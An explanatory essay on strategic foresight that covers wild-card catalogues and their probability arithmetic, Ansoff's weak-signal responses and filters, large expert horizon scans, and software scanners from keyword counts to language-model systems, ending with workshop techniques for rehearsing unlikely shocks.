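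iKnow asked how original each wild card was, from 1 for "fairly well known" to 5 for "too wild", a question that deserves more use than it has had. The phosphorus shortage scored 3.29, the water filter 2.86 and the fisheries 2.22. The phosphorus card was the most original of the three, and the Finnish experts rated it the least important. Three cards can't establish a pattern, but the same comparison across all 60 would help to show whether experts think stranger entries matter more.

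### Lists that reward likelihood

Some compilers include probability in the ranking. For RACE2050, an EU project on the future of transport, experts rated wild cards for likelihood as well as for their impact on different parts of the industry.

Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, did something similar on a larger scale in *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024). It listed 35 possible disruptions and ranked them by combined likelihood and impact. The top-ranked disruption was a world in which people cannot tell what is true, partly because AI-generated material floods the information they rely on. "Artificial intelligence runs wild", in which AI spreads faster than society can understand or govern it, was also in the top ten. A world war and a civil war in the United States were on the list but outside the top ten.

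This is a sensible way to rank risks, but it ranks wild cards low. If a government scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, a very unlikely catastrophe gets 5 (1 × 5), while a fairly likely nuisance gets 9 (3 × 3). The top of the list will therefore consist mainly of events that many people already expect, such as the Canadian AI entries. Both entries are also gradual changes by Hiltunen's test.

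A planner can avoid the problem by keeping the two scores separate and reading the list twice, first by expected damage and then by impact alone to bring up the wild cards.

### The chance that some wild card occurs

Each wild card is improbable, however well the catalogue is ranked. The Steinmüllers answered this objection in 2004 by considering the catalogue as a whole. They argued that the further ahead one looks, the more potential wild cards there are and the more likely it is that some will happen, so wild cards will largely shape the future in the long run.

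If a hundred cards each have a 1 per cent chance of occurring in a decade and are independent, like the hundred events discussed earlier, the chance that at least one occurs in that decade is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. The chance of two or more is 26 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 1 per cent. If each card has a 0.1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one falls to about 10 per cent. At Rockfellow's upper limit of 10 per cent each, at least one is almost certain. Petersen's reading of history suggests a low figure. For a catalogue of a hundred cards, one event in the seven decades before 2001 would correspond to a chance of about 0.14 per cent per card per decade, and a 13 per cent chance of at least one. A single event is a weak basis for an estimate, and Petersen expected wild cards to become more common. Still, if wild cards are called momentous under a strict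 definition, their frequency has to be estimated under the same definition, not a looser one.

The calculation also assumes that the cards are independent, but many catalogue entries depend on each other. Five of the ten wild cards that the Finnish team studied depend on algae fuel becoming important. In one, algae fuel replaces oil. In the others, a disease destroys the algae, terrorists attack the facilities that grow them, farmers run out of phosphorus, or Australia becomes the world's largest energy producer.

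In the extreme case, a hundred cards might form twenty groups of five, in which either all five events happen or none do. With only twenty independent chances, the probability of at least one event would be 18 per cent instead of 63. The expected number of events would still be one per decade, but they would come in clusters, so a government would have longer quiet periods and worse emergencies.

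None of this helps a planner choose a card. Under the original assumptions, if a planner learns at the end of the decade that at least one of the hundred events took place, the chance that any particular card was among them is still only 1.6 per cent. A ministry that prepares for ten of the hundred has a less than 10 per cent chance that any of those ten will happen, unless its ranking has picked out the likelier ones. Hauptman and Steinmüller acknowledge that a creative team can invent any number of plausible wild cards and that nobody can prepare for all of them. They recommend ranking the cards and watching for weak signals.

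The calculation better supports measures that work against many events at once. A precaution might cost €1 million and prevent €50 million of damage. If it helps against only one wild card with a 1 per cent chance, it saves €500,000 on average and is not worth buying. If it helps against any of thirty such cards, the chance of needing it at least once rises to 26 per cent, and the average saving rises to at least €13 million.

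For example, a hospital that can run for a month on paper records could keep working through a cyberattack, a long blackout or the AI shutdown scored above, and its managers would not need to know which was coming. The same ability would help with events that no compiler has thought of. Myllylä and colleagues similarly say that other wild cards remain hidden outside their own list, so governments need ways of making decisions that can cope with them.

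## How people scan for weak signals

Planners can't prepare for every wild card, but they can look for early evidence of those that may be coming. Horizon scanning is the organised search for such evidence across many fields. Scanners read research journals, trade papers and patents, talk to people who know a field well, and write down whatever seems new. Bengston (2013), in *Horizon Scanning for Environmental Foresight*, describes a template for these notes that covers the source, the possible consequences, what would show that the change is progressing, and a name and date.

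Scanners also have to decide how widely to look. Bengston gives the example of the car, which transformed the use of America's public lands and led people to create wilderness areas protected from road building. A forester who read only about forestry would have missed the car's effects. But scanning too widely may overwhelm managers with trivia.

### Acting before the facts are clear

Ansoff (1975) pointed out in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* that most of the firms caught unprepared by the oil crisis of the 1970s had modern forecasting and planning systems. Those systems needed definite information, so a firm could either wait for it and find out too late or accept vague information that couldn't support a detailed plan.

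Ansoff's solution was to match the response to the state of knowledge, starting with cheap measures and committing more money as the facts became clearer. The table applies the five states of knowledge to an invented coffee company.

| What the company knows | Example | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Something is developing | Growers in several countries seem unusually worried | Ask someone to follow news from the growing regions |
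| Where the threat comes from | A new leaf fungus has appeared in one region | Work out how much of its coffee comes from there |
| What form the threat takes | The fungus halves yields and could reach the main supplier in two years | Find other suppliers and avoid long contracts |
| What responses exist | Growers elsewhere have a resistant variety | Test the variety and negotiate a price |
| What each response would achieve | Switching costs €2 million and protects most of the supply | Switch |

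Ansoff's three kinds of response are awareness, flexibility and direct action. Each can concern either the outside world or the firm itself, which makes six. For example, following the news from coffee-growing regions is awareness of the outside world, and checking where the company's coffee comes from is awareness of the firm.

Mankelwicz and Kitahara place weak signals in the first two rows in *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*. They read Ansoff as saying that managers often notice such signals but then search for more information too little and too late.

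The scheme is hard to use. Hiltunen (2010) found in *Weak Signals in Organizational Futures Learning* that the full matrix of states and responses was complex, partly because it is hard to say how strong a signal is. Arnold (1981), an early German critic, objected in *Strategische Unternehmensführung und das Konzept der "Schwachen Signale"* that Ansoff gave no way to estimate the time between a signal and the event. The coffee company's choices depend heavily on its estimate of two years.

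Arnold also thought the scheme circular, because Ansoff advises a firm with only a vague sense of threat to watch its surroundings, which is how it got the signal. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because scanners have limited hours, so watching one thing more closely is a real decision, even if it takes few resources.

### What stops a signal from reaching a decision

In 1984 Ansoff described three filters between an event and a firm's decision. The surveillance filter lets through what the firm watches, so the coffee company will miss the fungus if nobody reads the farming press. The mentality filter lets through what fits people's existing beliefs, so a buyer who has seen many bad harvests may assume that this one will pass too. The power filter lets through what influential people will accept, and a purchasing director who has just signed a ten-year contract with the threatened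 region has a reason to suppress the report.

Ilmola and Kuusi (2006), in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*, tested ways of opening these filters at a global energy company in spring 2004. They called a filter wide if it let through many kinds of signal, and deep if it led people to argue a signal through in detail. They invited 170 managers and senior experts, divided them at random into four groups and asked for observations through an anonymous website. Two groups got an open question about anything that might challenge the company's strategy, and the other two got a narrower one about new opportunities. In all, 130 people sent in 342 signals.

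The narrower question produced 27 per cent fewer signals, but they were almost as varied. The three largest categories held 53 per cent of the signals from the open question and about 57 per cent of those from the narrower one. However, one question asked about challenges and the other about opportunities, so the narrower scope may not explain the whole drop in numbers.

Employees then rated the signals for relevance. Ilmola and Kuusi looked for signals with a low average rating and wide disagreement, meaning that most people dismissed them but a few thought them important. This rule is clever because ranking by average score, as iKnow did for its wild cards, would put these signals at the bottom.

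The groups developed the weak signals in different ways:

- People writing scenarios individually online covered 8.7 issues per scenario on average, and 40 per cent of their ideas were radical.
- A group that held one workshop covered 6.3 issues per description, and one of its six descriptions was radical.
- A group that held two workshops covered four issues per description, after deleting the parts that did not fit.

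The company changed the fourth group's task, so its results can't be compared. The other three groups' results fit the belief that groups talk themselves out of strange ideas. But the test covered only one company, the two workshop groups together produced only ten descriptions, and their tasks were not identical. Ilmola and Kuusi had also expected discussion to produce deeper arguments, yet the people working online wrote relatively long ones. The test also didn't show whether the radical ideas were any good. Ilmola and Kuusi acknowledge that wide filters let in noise as well as useful signals.

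Hiltunen studied the surveillance filter by asking futurists around the world where they find weak signals, and used 118 of the replies. Respondents rated patents highly for technology and politicians highly for politics. Scientists, academic journals and other futurists were rated well in many fields. One respondent recommended "scanning the scanners". This saves time, but if everyone does it, the same items will keep circulating, and a signal may look stronger only because more futurists have repeated it.

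### Hiltunen's future sign

People who disagree about how strong a signal is may be judging different things. Hiltunen's "future sign" has three dimensions, which match the distinctions Dufva draws: the issue, the signal of it, and somebody's interpretation.

Hiltunen adapted the idea from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished an object from the word for it and from a person's understanding of the word. For example, the English "dog" and the Finnish "koira" are different words for the same animal.

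Hiltunen's model places signs in a cube whose three dimensions are the number or visibility of signals, the number of events that have happened, and how well the observer understands what the sign means. A sign is stronger the further it is from the corner where all three are zero. H&M's sale of vintage clothes was a weak sign, close to that corner, while the international expansion of the phone company Nokia was a strong one.

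Two developments can be the same distance from the corner and still call for different responses. Suppose we score each dimension from 0 to 10. A much-publicised miracle battery that hardly anyone has built might score 9 for signals, 1 for events and 2 for understanding. A crop disease spreading through villages that reporters rarely visit might score 1, 9 and 2. Both are √(81 + 1 + 4), or about 9.3, from the corner, but an investor should be suspicious of the battery, while a farming ministry should send someone to look at the crops.

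Hiltunen did not intend the model to give exact values, so it is better to look at the dimensions separately. When hype or censorship makes the amount of news a poor guide to events, Hiltunen advises going back to the earliest sources.

### A scan with 790 respondents

The UN Environment Programme and the International Science Council, a body that represents scientific organisations, recently ran an unusually large scan. Its results appeared in the journal *Sustainability Science* in 2026. The work took eighteen months and had four stages:

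1. The organisers invited 6,000 scientists, policy professionals, civil-society workers and foresight practitioners to take part, and 790 people in 132 countries replied between May and July 2023. Each could submit up to three early signs of change, with evidence. The form had no ready-made categories, because these might have steered the answers. This produced about 1,200 distinct items.
2. Three teams of analysts sorted the items into 29 clusters. Their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect. Then 42 specialists considered the clusters against four scenarios for 2050. At the end of this stage there were 280 candidate signals.
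3. Of the original respondents, 512 rated the candidates for likelihood, impact and timing. To reach the shortlist, a signal had to be in the top quarter for impact and the top half for likelihood, unless at least five respondents had flagged it as a wild card. An expert panel then chose 20, aiming for a balance of subjects and regions.
4. In September 2024, 24 panel members filled in a 20 × 20 influence matrix. For each pair of signals, they judged how the growth of one would affect the other, from −3 for strongly restricting it to +3 for strongly promoting it.

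Two of the final 20 signals were about AI. One was about AI and human agency, including the danger that people will lose control of decisions to systems they don't understand. It was rated highly likely, global and potentially catastrophic. The other was the spread of autonomous and AI weapons, which was rated equally likely but less disruptive.

Many of the 20 signals hardly seem weak. Eighteen were rated "highly likely", and six scored low on novelty. One of those six was antimicrobial resistance, which the World Health Organization had already named among the top ten threats to global health. The shortlisting rule helps to explain this, because it favoured likely signals, as the Canadian government's ranking of disruptions did. Stranger items could qualify under the wild-card exception, but they still needed the panel's approval.

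The influence matrix gave each signal two centrality scores, one for how much it affects the other signals and one for how much they affect it. Both include indirect effects, which are calculated by multiplying the influence scores along a chain. If signal A promotes B by 2 and B promotes C by 3, A's indirect effect on C is 6 before rescaling.

Political decisions that ignore scientific evidence influenced the other signals most, and anxiety about the environment was the signal most influenced by the others. "AI and human agency" was among the five most influenced signals, but not among the five most influential.

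A centrality score adds up opinions about the links between items on one list, so AI's score does not mean that the panel thought AI would have little effect on the world. The score does not measure how likely an item is or how much harm it would do, and it leaves out effects on anything not on the list. This list was about planetary health and human wellbeing. AI's influence score would probably have been higher if the list had included office jobs, software security and the pace of mathematical research.

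The organisers also used a bootstrap of 10,000 runs to check which signals were central. A bootstrap recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. It can show whether a ranking depends on a few unusual scores, but it can't show whether the experts were right, because a mistaken belief about AI shared by all 24 would affect every run.

### Why most flagged items lead nowhere

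The scan cut 1,200 items to 20, but only a later check could show how many of the 20 mattered and how many important items the organisers threw away. Even good scanners will mostly pick out items that come to nothing, because important items are rare.

Suppose that 5 of 1,000 items matter, and that scanners flag 80 per cent of those 5 but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of the other 995. They flag 4 items that matter and about 100 that don't, so only about 1 in 26 flagged items matters. The scan is still useful, because an item picked at random has only a 1 in 200 chance of mattering.

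The next table shows what happens if the scanners improve, or if someone checks the flagged items again with the same accuracy. The numbers are rounded.

| | Items flagged | Flagged items that matter | Share that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scan | 104 | 4 | 4% |
| Scanners catch all five important items | 105 | 5 | 5% |
| Scanners wrongly flag only 1% of the rest | 14 | 4 | 29% |
| A second, independent check of the 104 | 13 | 3 | 24% |

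Cutting false alarms greatly raises the share of flagged items that are important, while catching every important item barely changes it. This matters even more when software does the reading, because it can go through far more items than people can.

Whether 1 in 26 is good enough depends on what the organisation does next. Suppose early action on an important item saves €1 million. A closer look at each of the 104 items might cost €1,000, or €104,000 in total, which is cheap if it helps to save up to €4 million. But if the organisation immediately launched a full response to every item, at €100,000 each, it would spend €10.4 million to save €4 million. If it did the second check first, it would spend about €1.4 million, including the cost of checking, and save about €3.2 million.

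This arithmetic underlies Ansoff's advice to start with cheap measures. Bengston describes a simpler version of that advice from the business scholars George Day and Paul Schoemaker, whose three responses are to watch and wait, to probe and learn, and to "believe and lead". But the savings depend on the second check being independent. If the same managers repeat the check with the same beliefs, they will probably make many of the same mistakes.

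### Whether anyone can recognise a signal in time

Arnold noticed that Ansoff used historical examples to illustrate the responses to vague information. Arnold suggested that weak signals may simply be information that people can identify as signals afterwards. An early-warning system would then really be a "late-warning system". Cevolini (2016) argues similarly in *The strongness of weak signals* that it is reasonable to worry about a weak signal only if it points to a big change, and that only someone who knows the outcome can know that it did.

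Sitra's *Tips utilising weak signals* describes the "TV monocle" of 1938, a device like a telephone receiver with a small screen and speaker. It never became popular, but people now watch most videos on their phones, so Sitra counts it as a signal of what could be. Anyone who had invested in personal screens in 1938 because of it would probably have lost their money, even though they were right about the future.

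In a passage that Hiltunen quotes, Pierre Rossel criticises weak-signal theory because it seems to assume that something, "almost someone", is sending us messages. If nobody is sending them, what counts as a signal depends on who is looking and what they expect to find. In *Weak signals as a flexible framing space for enhanced management and decision-making*, Rossel (2009) therefore wants analysts to examine their own biases and those of the organisation that commissioned the work.

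In hindsight, it is also easy to overlook the base rate, which is how rare real threats are among everything scanned. Peter Ho, the senior Singaporean official behind the country's scanning programme, recalled being persuaded that a system for finding hidden links between databases would have identified all but one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001. Even if that is true, it leaves out how many innocent people the system would have flagged. If the system had covered all 285 million people in the United States and wrongly flagged one in ten thousand, it would have flagged about 28,500 innocent people.

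Still, Cevolini's argument goes too far if it means that nobody can use a signal in advance. A doctor orders a biopsy without knowing that a lump is cancer, because enough similar lumps are. A scanner could reason the same way about an item with a 1 in 26 chance of mattering, but scanners usually haven't measured their rates as doctors have. They could start measuring them by keeping the dated notes that Bengston describes, including notes on items that came to nothing.

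Some argue that scanning is worthwhile even if it predicts nothing, because it trains people's attention. Singapore began its scanning programme after scenario planning had failed to anticipate the 2001 attacks and the 2003 outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS. *Thinking about the Future* (Tan and Hoo, 2008), a collection of accounts of the programme, says in its preface that nobody can predict the future, but that the programme is worth the effort if it challenges mindsets and gets separate ministries to share what they know. Ho hoped it would also teach officials to think less linearly.

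These aims are reasonable, but the accounts come from people who ran or supported the programme, and they don't compare its officials with others who did no scanning. *How Vigilant Companies Gain an Edge in Turbulent Times*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, offers some indirect support. In its research into 118 companies, the most vigilant stood out for how systematically they decided where to look, not for their tools. But well-run companies may be better at scanning as well as at everything else.

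Training attention also has a limit. Arnold gave the example of a driver who stays on high alert for so long that the alertness wears off. Scanning could wear down managers' alertness in the same way if 25 of every 26 warnings they read come to nothing.

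## How software scans for weak signals

People can read only a tiny share of the news and research that might contain a weak signal. Software can go through millions of documents, but it needs a rule for choosing which items to flag. Most programs flag words or subjects that are still rare but spreading quickly.

### Counting words

Janghyeok Yoon set out the standard recipe in 2012, in a paper on finding business opportunities in online news. It puts numbers on two of the three dimensions of Hiltunen's future sign. A keyword's degree of visibility (DoV) reflects how often it appears, and its degree of diffusion (DoD) reflects how many documents it appears in. People still have to supply the third dimension, the interpretation. The formulas are:

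DoV(i, j) = TF(i, j) / N(j) × (1 − w × (n − j))

DoD(i, j) = DF(i, j) / N(j) × (1 − w × (n − j))

- i is the keyword and j is the period, numbered from 1 for the oldest to n for the latest.
- TF(i, j) is the number of times the keyword appears in that period.
- DF(i, j) is the number of documents that contain it.
- N(j) is the total number of documents in the period.
- w is a constant that makes older periods count for less. *Detecting Emerging Technologies and their Evolution using Deep Learning* (2022), which applies the recipe over twelve periods, sets it at 0.05.

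Suppose the coffee company from the previous section collects 1,000 trade-press articles in each of three years. If w is 0.05, the years have weights of 0.90, 0.95 and 1. The counts below are invented, and growth is the compound yearly rate.

| Keyword | Articles containing it, by year | Average | DoD, first and last year | Growth per year | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 400, 410, 420 | 410 | 0.360, 0.420 | 8% | Well known but not strong |
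| Drought | 100, 150, 240 | 163 | 0.090, 0.240 | 63% | Strong signal |
| Auction | 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 0.018, 0.020 | 5% | Latent signal |
| Fungus | 4, 8, 18 | 10 | 0.0036, 0.018 | 124% | Weak signal |

The dividing lines are the medians, about 92 articles and 36 per cent growth. "Fungus" appears in fewer articles than the median but has a higher growth rate, which makes it a weak signal. "Auction" seems to grow by 5 per cent only because the formula gives less weight to the earlier years.

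Yoon's method repeats the calculation for visibility. If "fungus" appears 6, 20 and 54 times in total in three successive years, its DoV rises from 0.0054 to 0.054, or 216 per cent a year. A keyword has to qualify on both measures, so a word that one journalist uses forty times in a single article is excluded. *WISDOM* (2024), a later system that applies the same maps to topics instead of single words, lists this rule as a limitation because it discards anything that qualifies on only one measure.

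Small counts cause more trouble. A word that appears in one article, then two, then four has a growth rate of 111 per cent, almost as high as that of "fungus". The word could be the name of a new crop disease, but it could also be a brand name or a common misspelling.

### The Joint Research Centre's scans

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, began developing a scanner for research papers in 2018. Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues (2022), in *Weak signals in Science and Technologies in 2021*, describe how it worked that year:

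1. Software extracted terms from about 11 million recent papers and merged the variants into a dictionary of 7,884,935 concepts.
2. For each concept, it collected the matching papers since 1996 and calculated their "activeness", the share that were recent. If 36 of the 40 papers on a subject date from 2019 to 2021, its activeness is 90 per cent.
3. The team started with the highest scores and removed spelling mistakes, concepts with fewer than five papers, and sets of papers that had little in common.
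4. Analysts rebuilt the remaining searches by hand and added patents and EU research grants. The European Medicines Agency advised on medical subjects.

This left 93 weak signals, or about one concept in 85,000. They included Martian concrete, calcium batteries and earphones that track the wearer's health. The manual work was necessary because the software classes an old technology with a new name as new. Analysts also kept atomic-scale manufacturing, despite its activeness of only 44 per cent, because of its possible impact.

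One filter treats a paper as an outlier unless at least ten others in the set resemble it. This removes accidental groupings, such as papers that share only the name of a conference. It can also remove strange ideas, because a paper that breaks with existing research may not have ten similar ones for years.

The scans detected AI early, but the published lists showed little of this. The Joint Research Centre's *Weak signals in Science and Technologies 2019* lists neural networks as a sub-topic among 256 signals. Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues (2021) found so many signals about neural networks for the 2020 edition, *Weak signals in Science and Technologies*, that they merged them into one "mega weak signal". They listed deepfakes and text-to-image synthesis separately, a year before image generators became popular. For 2021 the team again detected many neural-network signals but left them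 out of the report.

That was understandable, since the Commission already knew in 2022 that neural networks existed, but knowing which kinds were growing fastest would have been useful. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. "Large language models" was later among the 221 weak signals for 2024, which Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini (2025) drew from patents and from papers published up to June 2023. When the list came out, the technology had been famous for more than two years.

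### Following topics over time

The same word can mean different things, so newer programs group whole documents by meaning. *BERTrend* (Boutaleb, Picault and Grosjean, 2024) divides a collection of documents into short periods and uses a neural network to convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Documents with similar numbers form a topic. If a topic closely resembles one from an earlier period, the program merges the two.

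A topic's popularity is the number of documents it has gathered so far. When no new documents arrive, the program multiplies the popularity by e^(−0.01 × d²), where d is the number of days since the last one. With weekly data, a topic keeps 61 per cent of its popularity after one empty week and about 9 per cent after two.

The program then compares each topic's popularity with the recent scores of all topics. It classes topics in the bottom tenth as noise and those in the top half as strong signals. A topic in between is a weak signal if its popularity is rising and noise if it is falling. Because the boundaries are relative, a quiet month can produce as many weak signals as a momentous one. In a test on 184,811 New York Times articles, the program classed 10 to 20 topics as weak signals at each two-day step.

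In that test, the new coronavirus showed up in January 2020 as a weak signal and became a strong one within days. When Boutaleb and colleagues gave the program a subject to watch, "Diseases, Outbreaks, Illnesses, Viruses", it detected the virus 12 days earlier, in an article of 6 January. An epidemiologist might well have chosen that subject in 2019, but the choice is much easier after a pandemic.

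Boutaleb and colleagues acknowledge that such a program is hard to test. Experts disagree about what counts as a weak signal, and there was no accepted set of correct answers or measure of success. They also say that weak signals and noise behave very similarly, so popularity alone can't reliably separate them.

### Scanning with language models

A large language model can read a fact and judge whether it is odd, which counting can't do. The program in *C-Unseen* (Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues, 2026) stores facts as a network of people, organisations and the links between them, with one snapshot for each year. A language model summarises the year's main story and picks out facts that conflict with it. The following year, it checks whether any new conflicting facts continue an earlier one. If they do, the program raises an alert.

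For example, in January 2024 OpenAI quietly removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses. The change was easy to dismiss at first, but six days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the American defence research agency DARPA on cybersecurity, and in June 2025 it won a defence contract reportedly worth $200 million.

The test data came from the history of OpenAI's Wikipedia page. It contained 773 facts from 2015 to 2025 and five events for the program to anticipate:

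- OpenAI's move to a capped-profit structure in 2019
- the removal and return of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023
- the copyright lawsuit from the New York Times in the same year
- the turn to defence work in 2025
- the conversion to a public benefit corporation, also in 2025

An alert counted as correct if it came between the first known precursor and the event, and shared enough distinctive words with the facts that led up to the event. The table gives results for the loosest requirement (one shared word) and the strictest (three). BEAM is an older program that counts small patterns of links in a network. The figures for C-Unseen and BERTrend are averages of five runs.

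| Program | Alerts | Events found, one word | Correct alerts, one word | Events found, three words | Correct alerts, three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Unseen | 50 | 5 of 5 | 44% | 4.2 of 5 | 16% |
| BERTrend | 45 | 4.2 of 5 | 16% | 1.4 of 5 | 4% |
| BEAM | 19 | 3 of 5 | 79% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| Yoon's recipe | 311 | 3 of 5 | 3% | Not possible | Not possible |

Yoon's method produces single words, so it can never match three. On the strictest test, C-Unseen had an F1 score of 0.27, against 0.07 for BERTrend. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of events found, on a scale from 0 to 1. C-Unseen's correct alerts came an average of one year before the event. The program's design mattered as well as the language model. When simply given every fact and asked for weak signals, the same model found all five events, but only 6 per cent of its 195 alerts were correct.

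Even so, about 42 of C-Unseen's 50 alerts failed the strictest test. Some of these may have been sensible warnings worded differently, since matching words is a crude way to score an alert.

Hindsight is a more serious concern. Wikipedia lacked some of the history leading up to the five events, so Lairgi and colleagues added 16 facts from news reports. Only 32 of the 773 facts are labelled as precursors, so these additions may include much of what the program had to find. Each fact is also dated by the year it happened, not the year an editor added it to the page. If an editor in 2024 wrote about an obscure decision from 2019 because it had turned out to matter, it would appear in the 2019 snapshot.

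The language model's training data may also have included accounts of all five events. To test this, Lairgi and colleagues replaced the names with invented ones, so that the Pentagon became "GovLaethas". The F1 score hardly changed with one shared word, but with three it fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The scores varied so much between runs that this fall could be due to chance. Changing the names also leaves the events the same, so a model could still recognise the story of a research body that turns itself into a company.

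### Would software have flagged the transformer?

The transformer is the neural-network design behind today's large language models. Researchers at Google published it in a June 2017 paper that built on an existing technique called attention.

Boutaleb and colleagues looked for this change in 367,248 computer-science abstracts from 2017 to 2023. Attention was a weak signal before June 2017 and a strong one soon afterwards, while the older recurrent networks declined. This is a success for the method, but they chose the example in hindsight because it was easy to interpret. Computer science had many other weak signals at the time, and the researchers don't report how many of those faded. Nobody could have run the test in 2017, because the neural network that sorted the abstracts was itself a transformer.

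A live scan in 2017 might therefore have included the attention mechanism in a long list of promising techniques. AI researchers would have learned nothing from the list, since they were writing the papers, but a ministry could have gained a lot, because ChatGPT was still more than five years away. Even so, the ministry would have learned only that the technique was spreading, not that it would lead to machines that could hold a conversation.

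A simple keyword scan would have had more trouble, because "transformer" also means a piece of electrical equipment. Suppose that 10,000 papers since 1996 mention the electrical kind, 2,000 of them in the past three years, and that 500 new papers mention the AI kind. The new papers raise the word's activeness only from 20 to 24 per cent. Counted separately, the AI papers would score 100 per cent, but someone has to know that the word has two meanings before separating them.

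All the methods that measure growth have the same difficulty. They count uses of a word or groups of similar documents, so they can't detect an idea until several people have written about it. When the transformer paper appeared, there was one document and no growth to measure. A company that keeps its research secret may produce no documents. Growth in the use of a word is also a trend, and weak signals were supposed to help planners see breaks that trends don't show. C-Unseen comes closer to that aim because it starts with facts that don't fit. It still works only if somebody has recorded the odd fact and a later fact confirms it.

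### What foresight experts use AI for

In mid-2025 the World Economic Forum and the OECD surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. Their report, *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), found that two thirds already used AI in their work. Of these users, 69 per cent used it to analyse or group trends, 63 per cent to develop scenarios and 60 per cent for horizon scanning. Some also used it to extend wild cards.

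Respondents mentioned saving time most often as a benefit, at 39 per cent, while 12 per cent mentioned new ideas. Among AI users, 43 per cent called it essential or highly useful, compared with 16 per cent of non-users. People who expected AI to be useful were probably the first to try it, so the gap doesn't show that using AI improves people's opinion of it.

The most common reservation, at 30 per cent, was that the output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Another 12 per cent objected that they couldn't see the sources or reasoning, so they had to check everything themselves. A further 10 per cent worried about bias, including a reliance on Western, English-language and historical material. This bias matters for scanning because a crop disease that only local farmers discuss may never appear in the data.

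The World Economic Forum and OECD also report a more basic doubt, that AI struggles with improbable signals and disruptions because it draws only on existing knowledge. People also have only existing knowledge, so this alone can't explain why AI would do worse. The survey recorded opinions about mid-2025 models and didn't test whether experts who used AI found more or better weak signals than those who didn't.

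## Workshops that rehearse an unlikely shock

Scans by people or software can miss a coming shock, so some organisations hold workshops in which participants imagine that an unlikely event has already happened and work out what they would do.

Ordinary scenario work often leaves out unlikely shocks. In the thesis *Writing on the Wall*, Van Notten (2005) found that many scenario studies contained no discontinuity, even though the field recommends scenarios as a way to prepare for one. The attacks of 11 September 2001 took one morning and changed airport security for decades. Yet after the financial crisis of 2008, many scenario analysts decided that short-lived events wouldn't much affect long-term patterns, which may be true of world population.

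Professional habits are part of the reason. Van Asselt, Mesman and van 't Klooster (2006) described how futurists handle their own doubts, partly by using experience as an anchor, and warned that this can lead to "certainification", where a doubtful claim comes to look certain. In a 2007 essay on strategic surprise, Peter Schwartz, who once ran scenario planning at Shell, and the consultant Doug Randall put more of the blame on denial, arguing that organisations often have the information they need and refuse to believe it.

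In a workshop, the facilitator announces that the event has happened. This keeps participants from dismissing it as too unlikely, and nobody has to risk their reputation by arguing that it might happen.

### Two procedures from intelligence analysis

*A Tradecraft Primer*, a CIA manual, describes structured methods for thinking about intelligence problems. Its introduction gives three reasons for using them: foreign events are complex, the information is incomplete and ambiguous, and the human mind has limits. Two of these methods deal with unlikely events.

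Analysts use high-impact/low-probability analysis when everyone agrees that an event is unlikely and few people have thought about its consequences. An energy ministry could apply it to the loss of a gas pipeline:

1. Define the event precisely. The pipeline that carries half the country's gas closes for three months, starting in January.
2. Describe one or more paths to it, such as a landslide on the seabed or a dispute with the supplier.
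3. Add triggers that could speed things up, such as a natural disaster or the sudden illness of a leader. People with different backgrounds should suggest these.
4. List what an observer would see early on each path. Before a dispute, the supplier might start to demand payment in advance.
5. Look for anything that could prevent the event or soften it, such as a terminal for gas that arrives by ship.

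"What if?" analysis suits a group that is convinced the event won't happen. It spends less time on the consequences and more on how the event could come about:

1. Assume that the event has happened. It is 1 March, and the pipeline has been closed since January.
2. Choose a trigger that could have started it.
3. Build an argument, from logic and evidence, that leads from the trigger to the event.
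4. Think backwards and state what must have happened at each stage. If the pipeline is still closed in March, nobody has repaired it. Perhaps only two ships in the region can do the work, and other companies had hired both.
5. Look for other paths to the same event.
6. List the early signs of each path, compare the consequences, and check for the signs at regular intervals.

The backward step is the most useful part of this example because officials who asked only whether the pipeline might break could have missed the shortage of repair ships, which would prolong any closure, whatever caused it.

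The procedure can also make the shock seem too likely. In a 1991 review of experiments, the psychologist Derek Koehler found that explaining how something could happen tends to make people more confident that it will. Analysts can limit this effect by writing down how likely they think the event is before they start, and by estimating the probability of each step afterwards. Even a convincing path has only a 0.8 per cent chance overall if it has four steps, each with a 30 per cent chance once the previous one has happened.

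American intelligence agencies teach these techniques widely but have seldom measured whether they improve analysis.

### Breaking a finished plan

Businesses and public bodies often run a looser version, which facilitators tend to call a black-swan workshop. Participants arrive with a finished plan or set of scenarios. The facilitator introduces a shock, and the group goes through the plan to find the first thing that fails, then whatever depended on it.

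For example, a water company might have planned for a drought and for the loss of its largest customer. Both scenarios assumed a normal supply of chlorine without mentioning it. In the workshop, the facilitator announces that the factory that makes most of the country's chlorine has closed. The planned reservoir no longer helps, because the company can't treat the water in it. Someone from purchasing then reports that the company has nine days' stock of chlorine and that its backup supplier buys from the same factory.

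The group has found a fault in the plan without knowing how likely the closure is. An ordinary supplier audit might have found it too, perhaps sooner, but the case for the workshop is that nobody had thought to order one.

### Practice in improvising

Another aim is to help people respond better to events that no plan covers. In *Wild cards, weak signals and organisational improvisation*, Mendonça, Cunha and colleagues (2004) proposed a "wild card management system" in which an organisation watches for weak signals of the wild cards it can anticipate and develops its ability to improvise responses to the rest. In 2009 the same four researchers applied these ideas to aircraft manufacturing and asset management.

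Improvising here means planning and acting at the same time, whereas in traditional foresight people plan first and act later. Miguel Pina e Cunha and two other management scholars developed this idea of improvisation in a 2012 paper, which the arts and research group FoAM quotes in *improv foresight*. The scholars argued that being alert is necessary but not enough, because someone still has to act on it.

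That is a fair criticism of scanning, but it also applies to many workshops. People who only talk about hiring water tankers don't find out that the contract needs a signature from someone on holiday, or that the tankers don't fit the company's valves. A discussion can show who needs to talk to whom, but practical skill probably requires a drill with real equipment.

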